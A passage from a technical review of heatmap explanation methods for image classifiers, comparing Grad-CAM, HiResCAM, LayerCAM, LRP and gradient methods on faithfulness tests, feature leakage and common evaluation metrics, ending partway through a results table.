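If the noise comes from nearby values that cancel, summing each neighbourhood should reveal the net effect. Rao and colleagues did this by blurring the finished maps with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation was a quarter of its width. The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of those around it. In the example with +60 and −40, a wide enough blur leaves positive heat only in the right cell.

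On VGG11, blurring greatly improved both Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the input layer beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. After blurring, both methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between their input-layer localisation scores and Grad-CAM's last-layer scores in the Grid Pointing Game.

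| Map and network | No blur | 17 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input×Gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Blurring with a kernel 129 pixels wide, which has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, removes the fine detail that distinguishes a pixel map from a CAM. It also lowers DiFull scores slightly because it spreads heat across the borders between photographs. But blurring needs no extra runs of the network, whereas SmoothGrad, an older way to reduce noise, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad also localised less well than blurring in every comparison except Input×Gradient on ResNet18.

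Rao and colleagues trace that exception to batch normalisation, which ResNet18 has and the standard VGG11 lacks. A batch normalisation layer shifts its inputs to centre on zero, which makes their signs close to random. Much of the information about whether a feature helps or hurts the class then moves into the constants that the layer adds, and Input×Gradient leaves those out. For example, a layer that computes 8 − x returns 3 when x is 5, but Input×Gradient gives −5 because it does not count the 8. To check this, Rao and colleagues blurred Input×Gradient maps for a VGG11 with batch normalisation, and wider kernels brought no consistent improvement either.

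Smoothed Integrated Gradients still worked on ResNet18, possibly because its values always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, no matter how the network uses its constants.

### Relevance propagation can fail in an equivalent network

In the extended paper, Rao and colleagues added LRP, which gave the best results. With the $z^+$ rule in most convolutional layers, it localised well in the Grid Pointing Game even at the input layer. But the result depended heavily on the rule. They also tried a rule with a parameter $\gamma$, which sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. Localisation was poor with $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, especially at the input, and good at higher values.

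Rao and colleagues think that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs at the last layer back to the pixels. The input map is then largely a projection of the last-layer map, and it looks clean partly because it leaves out some of what the network computed.

A more serious problem is that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same scores. Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the score

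$$S = x_1 + x_2 - x_2,$$

where each term comes from a separate unit. The second input can never affect the score, and its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. The $z^+$ rule ignores the negative term and divides the score of 2 in the ratio 2 to 3, so $x_1$ gets 0.8 and $x_2$ gets 1.2. The input with no influence gets 60% of the relevance.

Rao and colleagues did the same thing to VGG19 in DiFull. They inserted a layer with two extra units that each added up all the activity in the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign. The two sums cancelled in the next layer, so every score stayed the same. Nearly all of LRP's heat moved to the disconnected photographs.

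Guided Backpropagation has a similar weakness if the terms that cancel pass through ReLU. For the score $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative gradient and keeps the positive one, which gives $x_2$ a heat of 1. Gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients don't have this weakness, because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes, not on how its layers are arranged. A good DiFull score for LRP or Guided Backpropagation is therefore weaker evidence than the same score for Integrated Gradients.

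### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

DiFull does not test how a map distributes heat within the connected photograph, so Rao and colleagues describe good localisation on DiFull as necessary but not sufficient for a good method. For example, the plain gradient at ResNet18's last layer scores almost perfectly, although its map covers the connected photograph evenly whatever the photograph shows.

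Adebayo and colleagues tested a different requirement, that a heatmap should depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that stays the same in either case cannot explain what the network learned about the classes.

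| Method | Heat on disconnected photographs in DiFull | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Changes |
| Gradient | Almost none | Changes |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Almost none | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost none | Hardly changes |

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests and fails DiFull, while Guided Backpropagation does the reverse. These results are compatible. Randomising the network's weights changes both the feature maps and the global weight Grad-CAM gives each one, so its map changes. Grad-CAM still fails DiFull because it averages the gradients, which discards their locations. Guided Backpropagation does not highlight disconnected photographs, but within a connected one it mostly traces edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as essentially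 an edge detector.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On one index of structural similarity, its maps for the Inception v3 classifier stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's maps did.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had distorted these verdicts. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a sound method may highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determined the label. In one, each image joined two small photographs in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon. The photographs came from two groups of classes, and the label always matched the one from the first group. They trained a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

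For the trained network, Gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, and for one trained only on ordinary photographs, both methods highlighted the two pictures. Guided Backpropagation therefore responds to training when the task requires the network to ignore an object. Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye from a small number of examples, so their experiment shows that the method can pass, but not how often. They agree that a method whose maps don't depend on the network is useless for explaining it, but they object that the randomisation tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

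### A digit and an uninformative block

Gradient-based methods did much worse on a similar kind of composite image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made each image by stacking two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label. The other always held the same pattern, a square with diagonal lines. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

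A ResNet18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of both networks highlighted both the pattern and the digit. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Occlusion did the same.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. In a control experiment, they always put the digit at the top. Gradients and most of the other methods then highlighted only the digit, although LRP still highlighted the pattern on ResNet18. When they moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing, so these networks had learned to ignore the bottom block.

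To see how leakage arises, suppose an image has two positions. One holds +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other holds 0. A network can classify every image correctly by adding the two values. For the image (1, 0), the score comes entirely from the first position, but the gradient is 1 at both positions because a signal in the second would have changed the score just as much.

Shah and colleagues prove a more general version for images made of $d$ blocks, where the signal may appear in any of the first $d/2$. They consider an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer that separates the classes by the largest possible margin. For every image, the gradient has the same size in all $d/2$ blocks that could hold the signal and is zero in the rest. The theorem guarantees only that one such network exists, but trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

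These findings don't contradict the argument about unseen pixels. The network is connected to the block containing the pattern and would respond to a digit there, so the block is not an unseen region. Its gradient can be high even if its present content contributes nothing. Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but point out that users could easily take the highlighting to mean that the pattern itself influenced the prediction.

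We can also be less sure here that the pattern should get zero heat. The score can change even when the prediction doesn't, and Occlusion highlights a region only if covering it lowers the score. Its heat on the pattern therefore suggests that the pattern had some effect on the score, perhaps as evidence that no digit was there.

Changing the network can remove the leakage. When Shah and colleagues made networks more robust by training them on images altered slightly to mislead them, the networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found leakage in Integrated Gradients maps for a network with 99.17% accuracy, then reduced it markedly by correcting the network with a single cleaned example, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Both results suggest that the heat on the pattern appears because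 the network is sensitive to it, unlike Grad-CAM's heat on a disconnected photograph.

It is unclear why Yona and Greenfeld saw no leakage, since their relevant photograph also changed position. Their network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the irrelevant pictures varied, while the pattern in the digit images was always the same. Either difference could matter. Shah and colleagues' measurements are stronger because they counted how many of the highest gradients fell on the pattern across the whole test set.

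Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary photographs. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, blacked out the rest, and trained a new network on the result. They then did the same with the pixels with the smallest gradients. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever they kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels. When the gradients came from the robust networks, the first network was more accurate, as expected. The procedure assumes that a retrained network relies on the same features as the original, which they name as its main limitation.

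## Does weighting each location separately cure the fault?

Grad-CAM highlights cells that the head ignores because it averages the gradients, so the obvious repair is to leave out the averaging. Draelos and Carin proposed this in 2020, in a paper they revised in 2021, and called the method HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping). It multiplies each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient and then adds up the maps:

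$$H(i,j) = \sum_k g_k(i,j)\, A_k(i,j).$$

The remaining steps (ReLU, rescaling and enlargement) are the same as for Grad-CAM. Weighting each location separately cures the fault for disconnected cells, but on the masked VGG16, HiResCAM also leaves out pixels that the network can use.

In the earlier example with two feature maps of four cells, the head is linear, so the gradients are simply its weights:

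$$W_1 \odot A_1 + W_2 \odot A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each cell by the matching cell. The four values add up to the class score, 2. The bottom row is zero, and it stays zero even if the 3 in the first feature map becomes 30. After ReLU, only the top-left cell is positive, and it is the only cell that raised the score. Grad-CAM, by contrast, put its highest value in the bottom row.

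HiResCAM can also tell apart two identical dogs, one in the seen part of an image and one in the unseen part, which no method with global weights can do.

### The guarantee for a single layer

The example comes out exactly because the head has only one layer. Suppose a network's last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer with weights $W_k(i,j)$ and a constant $b$. The class score is

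$$S = b + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k W_k(i,j)\, A_k(i,j).$$

The gradient with respect to each cell is $W_k(i,j)$. Putting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives

$$H(i,j) = \sum_k W_k(i,j)\, A_k(i,j), \qquad \sum_{i,j} H(i,j) = S - b.$$

The HiResCAM map is therefore the class score, without its constant term $b$, split by location. Draelos and Carin compare it to a regression, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ show how much each variable contributed in a particular case. Leaving out $b$ does no harm because it is the same for every image and so cannot explain why one image scored higher than another.

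HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer. It covers networks that pool each feature map before the linear layer, but in those networks, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map as the original CAM.

The guarantee does not hold for the map that users see, because that map has been through ReLU and no longer adds up to the score. In the example, ReLU removes the −2, so the map adds up to 4. The map also explains the score for one class, not the choice between classes. A cell that adds 4 points to both "dog" and "wolf" is hot on both maps but has no effect on which of the two scores higher.

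Rao and colleagues note that a 2020 paper on object detection had already used the same product of gradients and feature maps, under the name DetGrad-CAM.

### Heads with several layers

VGG16 has three fully connected layers, so the proof does not apply to it. A disconnected cell still gets exactly zero, because its gradient is zero regardless of the rest of the head. This is enough to pass the tests on composited images.

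For connected cells the exact split can fail. Suppose two cells have values $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the head computes

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 3).$$

If both values are 2, the score is 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell 2, for a total of 4. The total is 3 higher than the score because the map omits the constant −3 inside the hidden layer. With a single layer, the missing constant is the same for every image, but here it contributes to the score only when the hidden unit is on, so the gap between the map's total and the score varies between images.

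A cell that matters can also get no heat at all, because HiResCAM shares the plain gradient's weakness when a score levels off. Take a head that computes

$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2),$$

The score is 1 with both values at 2, and it would be 0 if both cells were empty. But both gradients are zero, so the HiResCAM map is blank.

If no layer adds a constant, the cells' shares add up to the score, even in a head with several ReLU layers. But each cell's share also depends on which hidden units the other cells activate, so removing the cell may not lower the score by that amount.

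Draelos and Carin therefore offer no guarantee for these heads. For sensitive uses, they recommend either CAM with the short head or HiResCAM with a network that ends in one fully connected layer. Both options restrict the network as well as the method, so someone who has to explain an existing VGG16 cannot follow the recommendation without changing the model.

### How far apart are the two maps on ordinary photographs?

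Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines around objects of 20 classes. They used ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, both pretrained on ImageNet. These networks normally end in global average pooling, which would have made the comparison pointless, so the researchers replaced the pooling with an extra convolutional layer of 512 filters followed by one fully connected layer. They trained the networks on 7,087 images using only the class labels and tested them on 1,449 others.

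The distance between a method's map and the locations the network had used was the square root of the summed squared differences. Averaged within each class, Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class on both networks.

The zeros follow from the proof above rather than from the experiment, because the reference map is the HiResCAM map and the method was compared with itself. The Grad-CAM figures show that the two methods differ on trained networks and real photographs, without masked weights or composited images. It is harder to say whether 0.63 or 3.03 is a large difference, since the paper gives no reference value, such as the distance between the maps for two different classes.

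They also measured localisation by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the heatmap and the outline divided by the area covered by at least one of them. They chose the best cut-off for each method, class and network to turn a heatmap into a region.

| Network | Grad-CAM, mean IoU | HiResCAM, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |

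Grad-CAM did slightly better overall, though HiResCAM did better on nine of the 20 classes with the DenseNet and on five with the ResNet.

Draelos and Carin treat the IoU of a faithful method as evidence about the network, and they interpret HiResCAM's low values as a sign that their networks made some use of the background. But a network that ignored the background and used only a dog's face would also get a low IoU, and they themselves point out that classifiers tend to concentrate on small, distinctive parts of an object.

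### Viewers preferred the less faithful map

The researchers then asked people to compare the two ResNet heatmaps for 250 randomly chosen pairs of an image and a class. The heatmaps appeared side by side, in random order and without method names. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five people answered each question, which gave 3,750 answers from 42 workers.

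Respondents more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be the bigger of the two in 16 of the 20 classes, the smoother or rounder in all 20, and the more focused in 18. The table gives the percentage of answers in favor of each method for five of the classes. In the remaining answers, respondents rated the two maps as similar.

| Class | Bigger: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM | Smoother or rounder: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM | More focused on the object: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM |
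|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 71 / 14 | 52 / 38 | 53 / 26 |
| Sofa | 67 / 27 | 70 / 20 | 80 / 13 |
| Person | 52 / 36 | 68 / 25 | 65 / 22 |
| Bus | 44 / 38 | 47 / 27 | 38 / 47 |
| Potted plant | 22 / 68 | 50 / 40 | 40 / 45 |

For most classes, people thought the map that departs from the network's calculation was better focused on the object, which is troubling for anyone who judges heatmaps by eye. The 250 pairs were spread over 20 classes, so the figures for any single class rest on few images, but the overall tendency is clear.

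Potted plants are the exception. In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM highlights only the plant, while HiResCAM shows that the network also used other parts of the picture. So Grad-CAM can highlight too large an area, but it can also hide a network's reliance on the surroundings, which is one of the main things people make heatmaps to find.

Draelos and Carin found a more worrying case in chest scans. They trained a network on RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 CT scans labelled with 83 abnormalities, and made HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps for two lung findings. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for relying on the wrong organ. These two examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

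The same paper argues that Grad-CAM's larger maps are useful for weakly supervised segmentation, which aims to outline whole objects using only image labels. Classifiers often rely on a small part of an object, and segmentation requires the heat to spread from that part over the rest. I think it is reasonable to use Grad-CAM for this purpose, provided nobody then presents the segmentation map as an explanation.

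### The opposite error

On the masked VGG16, HiResCAM scores 0.0 in the dead zone, but its maps are blank from pixel row 89 down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the blank area covers 61% of the image, although only 24% is hidden from the network. Rows 89 to 170 are blank in the maps even though they can change the network's score.

The fault comes from the last step, when software enlarges the grid of cells to the size of the image. The software draws each cell over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, but the cell's value depends on a field of 196 by 196 pixels. A cell near the middle of the grid therefore depends on up to 77% of the image, while its heat appears on about 0.5% of it (slightly more after blending with its neighbours).

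Suppose the network recognises an animal by its legs, which lie around pixel row 120. The network's head receives information about them only through the top five rows of cells, the lowest of which is drawn over pixel rows 65 to 80. If the legs raise the score, the heat appears in those five rows, on the animal's back or whatever else is above the legs. The map shows the legs as cold, so a viewer would conclude that they did not matter.

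HiResCAM correctly gives zero to the nine disconnected rows of cells, but it mistakenly treats each cell as if it stood for the pixels beneath it. All CAM methods make this mistake, including on networks without a mask, where it shifts heat instead of leaving a large blank. Grad-CAM does put heat on pixel rows 89 to 170, but much of it comes from cells that the head never used, so any overlap with pixels that mattered is partly luck.

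$\mu$ cannot detect the blank area because it measures only how much of the heat lies in the dead zone. A map with a single hot spot anywhere in the top 170 rows would also score zero.

How serious the omission is depends on how much rows 89 to 170 influence the cell. A pixel at the edge of a receptive field reaches the cell through far fewer connections than one in the middle, so row 170 probably has very little influence, and the rows just below 88 have much more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues do not measure this influence, but they could have added up the absolute values of Input×Gradient over rows 89 to 170 and compared the total with that for the rest of the picture.

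One remedy is to make the map from an earlier layer, where cells are smaller and have narrower receptive fields. The table shows how the blank area of the masked VGG16 would shrink, given the blending of neighbouring cells and the lowest row at each stage that can affect the score.

| Where the map comes from | Map is blank from pixel row | Blank share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 89 | 61% |
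| Before the fourth pooling layer | 133 | 41% |
| Before the third pooling layer | 155 | 31% |
| Before the second pooling layer | 166 | 26% |
| Before the first pooling layer | 169 | 25% |
| Image | 171 | 24% |

Moving one block back would remove about a third of the blank area, but the exact split holds only at the last convolutional layer. Applied at the input image, HiResCAM is the same as Input×Gradient, whose maps are in exactly the right place but noisy. The last convolutional layer gives a clean map that is only roughly in the right place. I don't know of a layer that gives a clean map in exactly the right place.

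### LayerCAM

LayerCAM also weights each location separately, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. It passed the grid test with separate classifiers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left LayerCAM for future work. On their masked network, it would also have to score zero in the dead zone, and its last-layer maps would be blank over the same 61% of the image.

In the example with two feature maps, LayerCAM gives the same result as HiResCAM after ReLU, with 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. The methods can differ when several feature maps respond at one location. Suppose one adds 4 points to the score there and another subtracts 5. HiResCAM sums these to −1, which ReLU sets to 0. LayerCAM drops the −5 and shows 4, so the cell is hot even though it lowered the score overall. LayerCAM therefore highlights any location with some evidence for the class, while HiResCAM highlights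 only those where that evidence outweighs the evidence against it.

Cai lists one more related method, GradCAM Elementwise, which applies ReLU to each product of gradient and feature map before summing them. When the feature maps have no negative values, as is usual after ReLU, this is the same as LayerCAM.

LayerCAM does well on some other measures. Eshghi and colleagues report that on VGG16 it can improve deletion scores while keeping strong insertion scores. Deletion scores measure how fast the network's confidence falls as the pixels the map highlights most strongly are removed, and insertion scores measure how fast confidence recovers as those pixels are put back. They conclude that a map can be both finely detailed and faithful.

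*On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, used HiResCAM and LayerCAM to explain an animal detector for aerial photographs. The researchers preferred them to Grad-CAM because the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden, and its averaging over the whole image loses spatial detail. This reason is sensible, but the receptive fields limit how much detail either method can recover.

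### Comparisons from 2026

The recent comparisons do not show a clear advantage for HiResCAM, but neither of the two below was in a position to.

In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned malicious programs into images and trained a network to sort them into 17 families. They made Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the same network and subtracted one from the other. The largest difference in the examples they show was 0.0000003 on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged this negligible and used only Grad-CAM after that.

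They attribute the agreement to the small size of the last feature maps, which have 7 by 7 cells. I think this is wrong. The feature maps in the example earlier in this section have only 2 by 2 cells, yet the methods disagree about which row is hot. The methods agree in the malware study because its network uses global average pooling, and the remaining difference is rounding error. Using Grad-CAM alone was harmless in this study, but a reader who accepted the explanation might expect the methods to agree on any network with small feature maps.

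Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, did find differences between individual maps, but no winner. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye damage in retinal photographs, then compared the heatmaps for 49 correctly classified images with lesions that experts had outlined. They measured the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) and the share of images in which the hottest point fell on a lesion.

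| Measure | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, all lesions | 0.1261 | 0.1263 | 0.622 |
| Hottest point on a lesion | 12.24% | 16.33% | 0.754 |

The percentages represent six and eight images. Grad-CAM overlapped more with haemorrhages (0.078 against 0.067 for HiResCAM), while HiResCAM overlapped more with hard exudates, which are fatty deposits (0.081 against 0.050 for Grad-CAM). Verma and colleagues warn against reading these small differences as evidence for either method, and add that overlap with lesions does not establish what the network relied on.

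Their network makes the comparison even harder to interpret because it is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch draw information from all the others. They took the maps from inside the last block, where a patch's values may already reflect any part of the retina, and the network mixes these values further before computing the class score. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this arrangement. A cell's heat appears only over its own patch, even though the cell can draw on the whole image. The grid is also coarse for this purpose, since each of its 256 cells covers 14 by 14 pixels and many lesions are much smaller.

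The name "High-Resolution" can make people forget that HiResCAM's maps may be coarse. *Digital pathology of the living brain* uses brain scans to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It chose HiResCAM on the grounds that global averaging is "diagnostically catastrophic" for structures that take up less than 1% of the brain. Its maps have 6 × 7 × 5 cells, which the software enlarges to 49 × 58 × 47 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels). The study calls the enlarged map full-resolution, although each original cell covers about 640 voxels. A structure that filled 1% of the enlarged grid would be about the size of two cells.

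## Which networks in use are exposed, and do common checks detect the fault?

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, which loses information only if the gradients differ between cells. In many widely used classifiers they don't, so Grad-CAM is as accurate there as HiResCAM. Other designs are exposed to the fault, and the usual measures of heatmap quality would mostly miss it.

### Networks that average before one linear layer

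Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks that replace each feature map with its mean and pass the means through one linear layer. The class score then depends on map $k$ only through its mean, so its gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every cell of the map, where $w_k$ is the map's weight in the linear layer and $Z$ is the number of cells. Because these gradients are equal, Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change them. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer after rescaling, if they treat negative values the same way.

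A standard ResNet's head therefore uses every location in this layer, so the fault does not arise when Grad-CAM is applied here. A cell may still add nothing to the score because its features are zero or their contributions cancel, but Grad-CAM then shows it as cold. Enlarging the map can still put heat over the wrong pixels, as with any CAM method.

XGrad-CAM also gives the same map, since a weighted average of equal gradients is still $w_k/Z$. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ may give a different map, because they drop negative gradients and can highlight a cell that lowered the score. That is a different error, since the head does use the cell.

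The three methods are sure to agree only when applied to the feature maps that enter the averaging step. In a ResNet, these are the output of the last block, after it has added a copy of its input and applied ReLU. If the methods are applied to the output of the last convolution inside that block instead, the ReLU lies between the maps and the head. It blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so the gradients vary within a feature map. A network is exempt at the chosen layer if the gradients within each feature map are all equal, which can be checked with one backward pass.

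If a network averages each map, the gradient is the same at every cell of that map, because each cell affects the score only through the map's mean. This holds even when several layers follow the averaging. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then still agree with each other, although their values may no longer add up to the score.

### Designs that weight locations unequally

| Between the feature maps and the score | Gradients within one feature map |
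|---|---|
| Average of each map, then one or more layers | Equal |
| Flattened maps and fully connected layers, as in VGG | Different for each cell |
| More convolutional layers, as when the map comes from an earlier layer | Different for each cell |
| Average and maximum of each map | Different at the strongest cell |
| Attention pooling | Dependent on the attention each cell receives |
| A detector's head for one box | Zero for cells the head does not read |

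An ordinary VGG16 has learned weights for every cell, so it is unlikely to ignore a whole region, though Grad-CAM can still misstate how much a region matters. VGG16's last pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each block of four cells, so the gradients for the other three are exactly zero. Grad-CAM gives all four cells the same weight, but this shifts heat by only one cell.

Taking the map from an earlier layer exposes even a ResNet, and can also mislead someone studying how the network works. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) made Grad-CAM maps at four stages of a small network that recognises hand signs. The first-stage maps traced edges everywhere, and the last-stage maps covered the hand. Ahmed and Syfullah concluded that the network learns to reject the background between the second and third stages.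 But Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps taken near the input of VGG11 traced edges regardless of class, so part of the progression may come from the method. Ahmed and Syfullah also point out that accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points when they removed the second stage and by 11.33 when they removed the third. But it fell by 11.24 when they removed the first, so these losses are weak evidence of where the network rejects the background.

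The head of the same network takes both the average and the maximum of each feature map. Let $u_k$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the average, and $v_k$ the gradient with respect to the maximum. The score's gradient with respect to each cell is then $u_k/Z + v_k$ at the strongest cell and $u_k/Z$ elsewhere. Grad-CAM replaces both values with $(u_k+v_k)/Z$.

Suppose $u_k$ and $v_k$ are both 1, and one of this network's 14 × 14 maps (196 cells) has a 10 on a finger, a 9 on a locker behind it and zeros elsewhere. HiResCAM gives the finger 10.05 and the locker 0.05. Grad-CAM gives them 0.10 and 0.09, so the locker looks almost as important as the finger. However, in the eight examples that Ahmed and Syfullah show, the heat peaked on the hand, including in four pictures with busy backgrounds.

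Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The network computes a weight $p(i,j)$ for each location from the image, and the weights add up to 1. If these weights are held fixed, the gradient is $w_k\,p(i,j)$ and its average over the map is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} w_k\,p(i,j) = \frac{w_k}{Z}.$$

This is the weight Grad-CAM would use if the network had taken a plain average, so the attention weights have no effect on the heatmap. If two identical dogs receive 99% and 1% of the attention, Grad-CAM highlights them equally. This result is exact only when the attention weights are fixed. In a real network they depend on the feature maps, which adds terms to the gradient.

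Object detectors may be the most practical case. Eshghi and colleagues note that a CAM-style map can explain the score of a single box instead of a whole image. Some detectors compute that score only from the feature-map cells inside the box, so the gradients for all other cells are zero. If the picture shows two dogs, Grad-CAM for the first dog's box should also highlight the second dog. DiFull creates the same situation by changing the head, but in these detectors it is part of the normal design.

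### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image by a list of numbers called a token. Many of these networks add a class token, which collects information from the patches, and compute the class score from that token alone. The patch tokens that leave the last block therefore do not affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map computed from them would be blank.

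Further back, the class token draws on the patches with unequal attention weights, much as attention pooling does. Averaging the gradients should lose information there too, but this is a prediction, because the unseen-region experiments of Rao and colleagues and of Taimeskhanov and colleagues all used convolutional networks. Extending them to transformers would take care, because patches exchange information in every block. Hiding a patch from the class token in the last block is not enough if its contents have already reached other patches.

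Eshghi and colleagues describe several competing ways to explain transformers: following attention weights, passing relevance backwards or learning prompts. They warn that attention alone is not an explanation, and list aligning tokens with pixels as an unsolved problem.

### How common is the fault?

No known study measures how often this fault affects unmodified networks. The masked VGG16 and DiFull both have altered heads, and Draelos and Carin replaced the pooling in their ResNet and DenseNet because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would otherwise have produced matching maps.

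Taimeskhanov and colleagues list ResNet among the networks to test next, but their mask would not transfer easily. A cell in ResNet18's last feature maps has a receptive field 435 pixels tall. Even if only the top row of cells stayed connected, the network could see all but the bottom six of 224 pixel rows. Creating a useful unseen region would require processing parts of the image separately, as DiFull does, or cutting connections much earlier in the network. Either change would make the result less informative about standard ResNets, for which the equal gradients already give an answer.

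### What average drop, deletion and insertion can detect

Four measures are common in this literature. Average drop and average increase both multiply the image by the heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, so that cold areas go dark. Write $y$ for the network's confidence in the class on the full image and $o$ for its confidence on the masked image. The drop for one image is

$$100 \times \frac{\max(0,\,y-o)}{y},$$

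and average drop is the mean over many images. Average increase is the percentage of images for which $o$ is greater than $y$.

Highlighting a region the network cannot see normally changes neither measure, so tuning Opti-CAM by average drop could not have revealed its fault. However, if the values there are so high that scaling dims the rest of the map, the network's confidence may fall.

Deletion and insertion scores are areas under the curve of the network's confidence as pixels are removed or restored, from hottest to coldest. A small area is good for deletion and a large one for insertion. Heat on an unseen region does affect both scores, because removing or restoring a pixel there uses a step without changing the confidence.

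The size of the penalty depends on the order. Suppose confidence falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 while the hottest 10% of the image disappears, which gives an area of 0.05. Now add a false hot spot covering 5% of the image, in a region the network cannot see:

| Rank of the false hot spot | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| No false hot spot | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Just after the pixels that matter | 0.05 | 0.95 |
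| Evenly mixed with them | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Before all of them | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The insertion figures hold only if confidence rises in the same way as it fell. A false spot slightly cooler than the real evidence does not worsen the score. A worse score does not prove that a map has a false spot, because ranking the useful pixels poorly can have the same effect. Nobody knows the best possible area under the curve for an ordinary image, whereas the correct amount of heat in an unseen region is zero.

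Randomisation tests do not detect the fault either, because Grad-CAM's maps change with the network's weights whether or not the maps highlight the right regions.

### A map that explains nothing

Samuele Poppi and three colleagues showed how easily a useless map can do well. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, they built Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map leaves it almost unchanged. They scored it against real methods on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. These are the percentages for VGG16:

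| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 11.59 | 14.95 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
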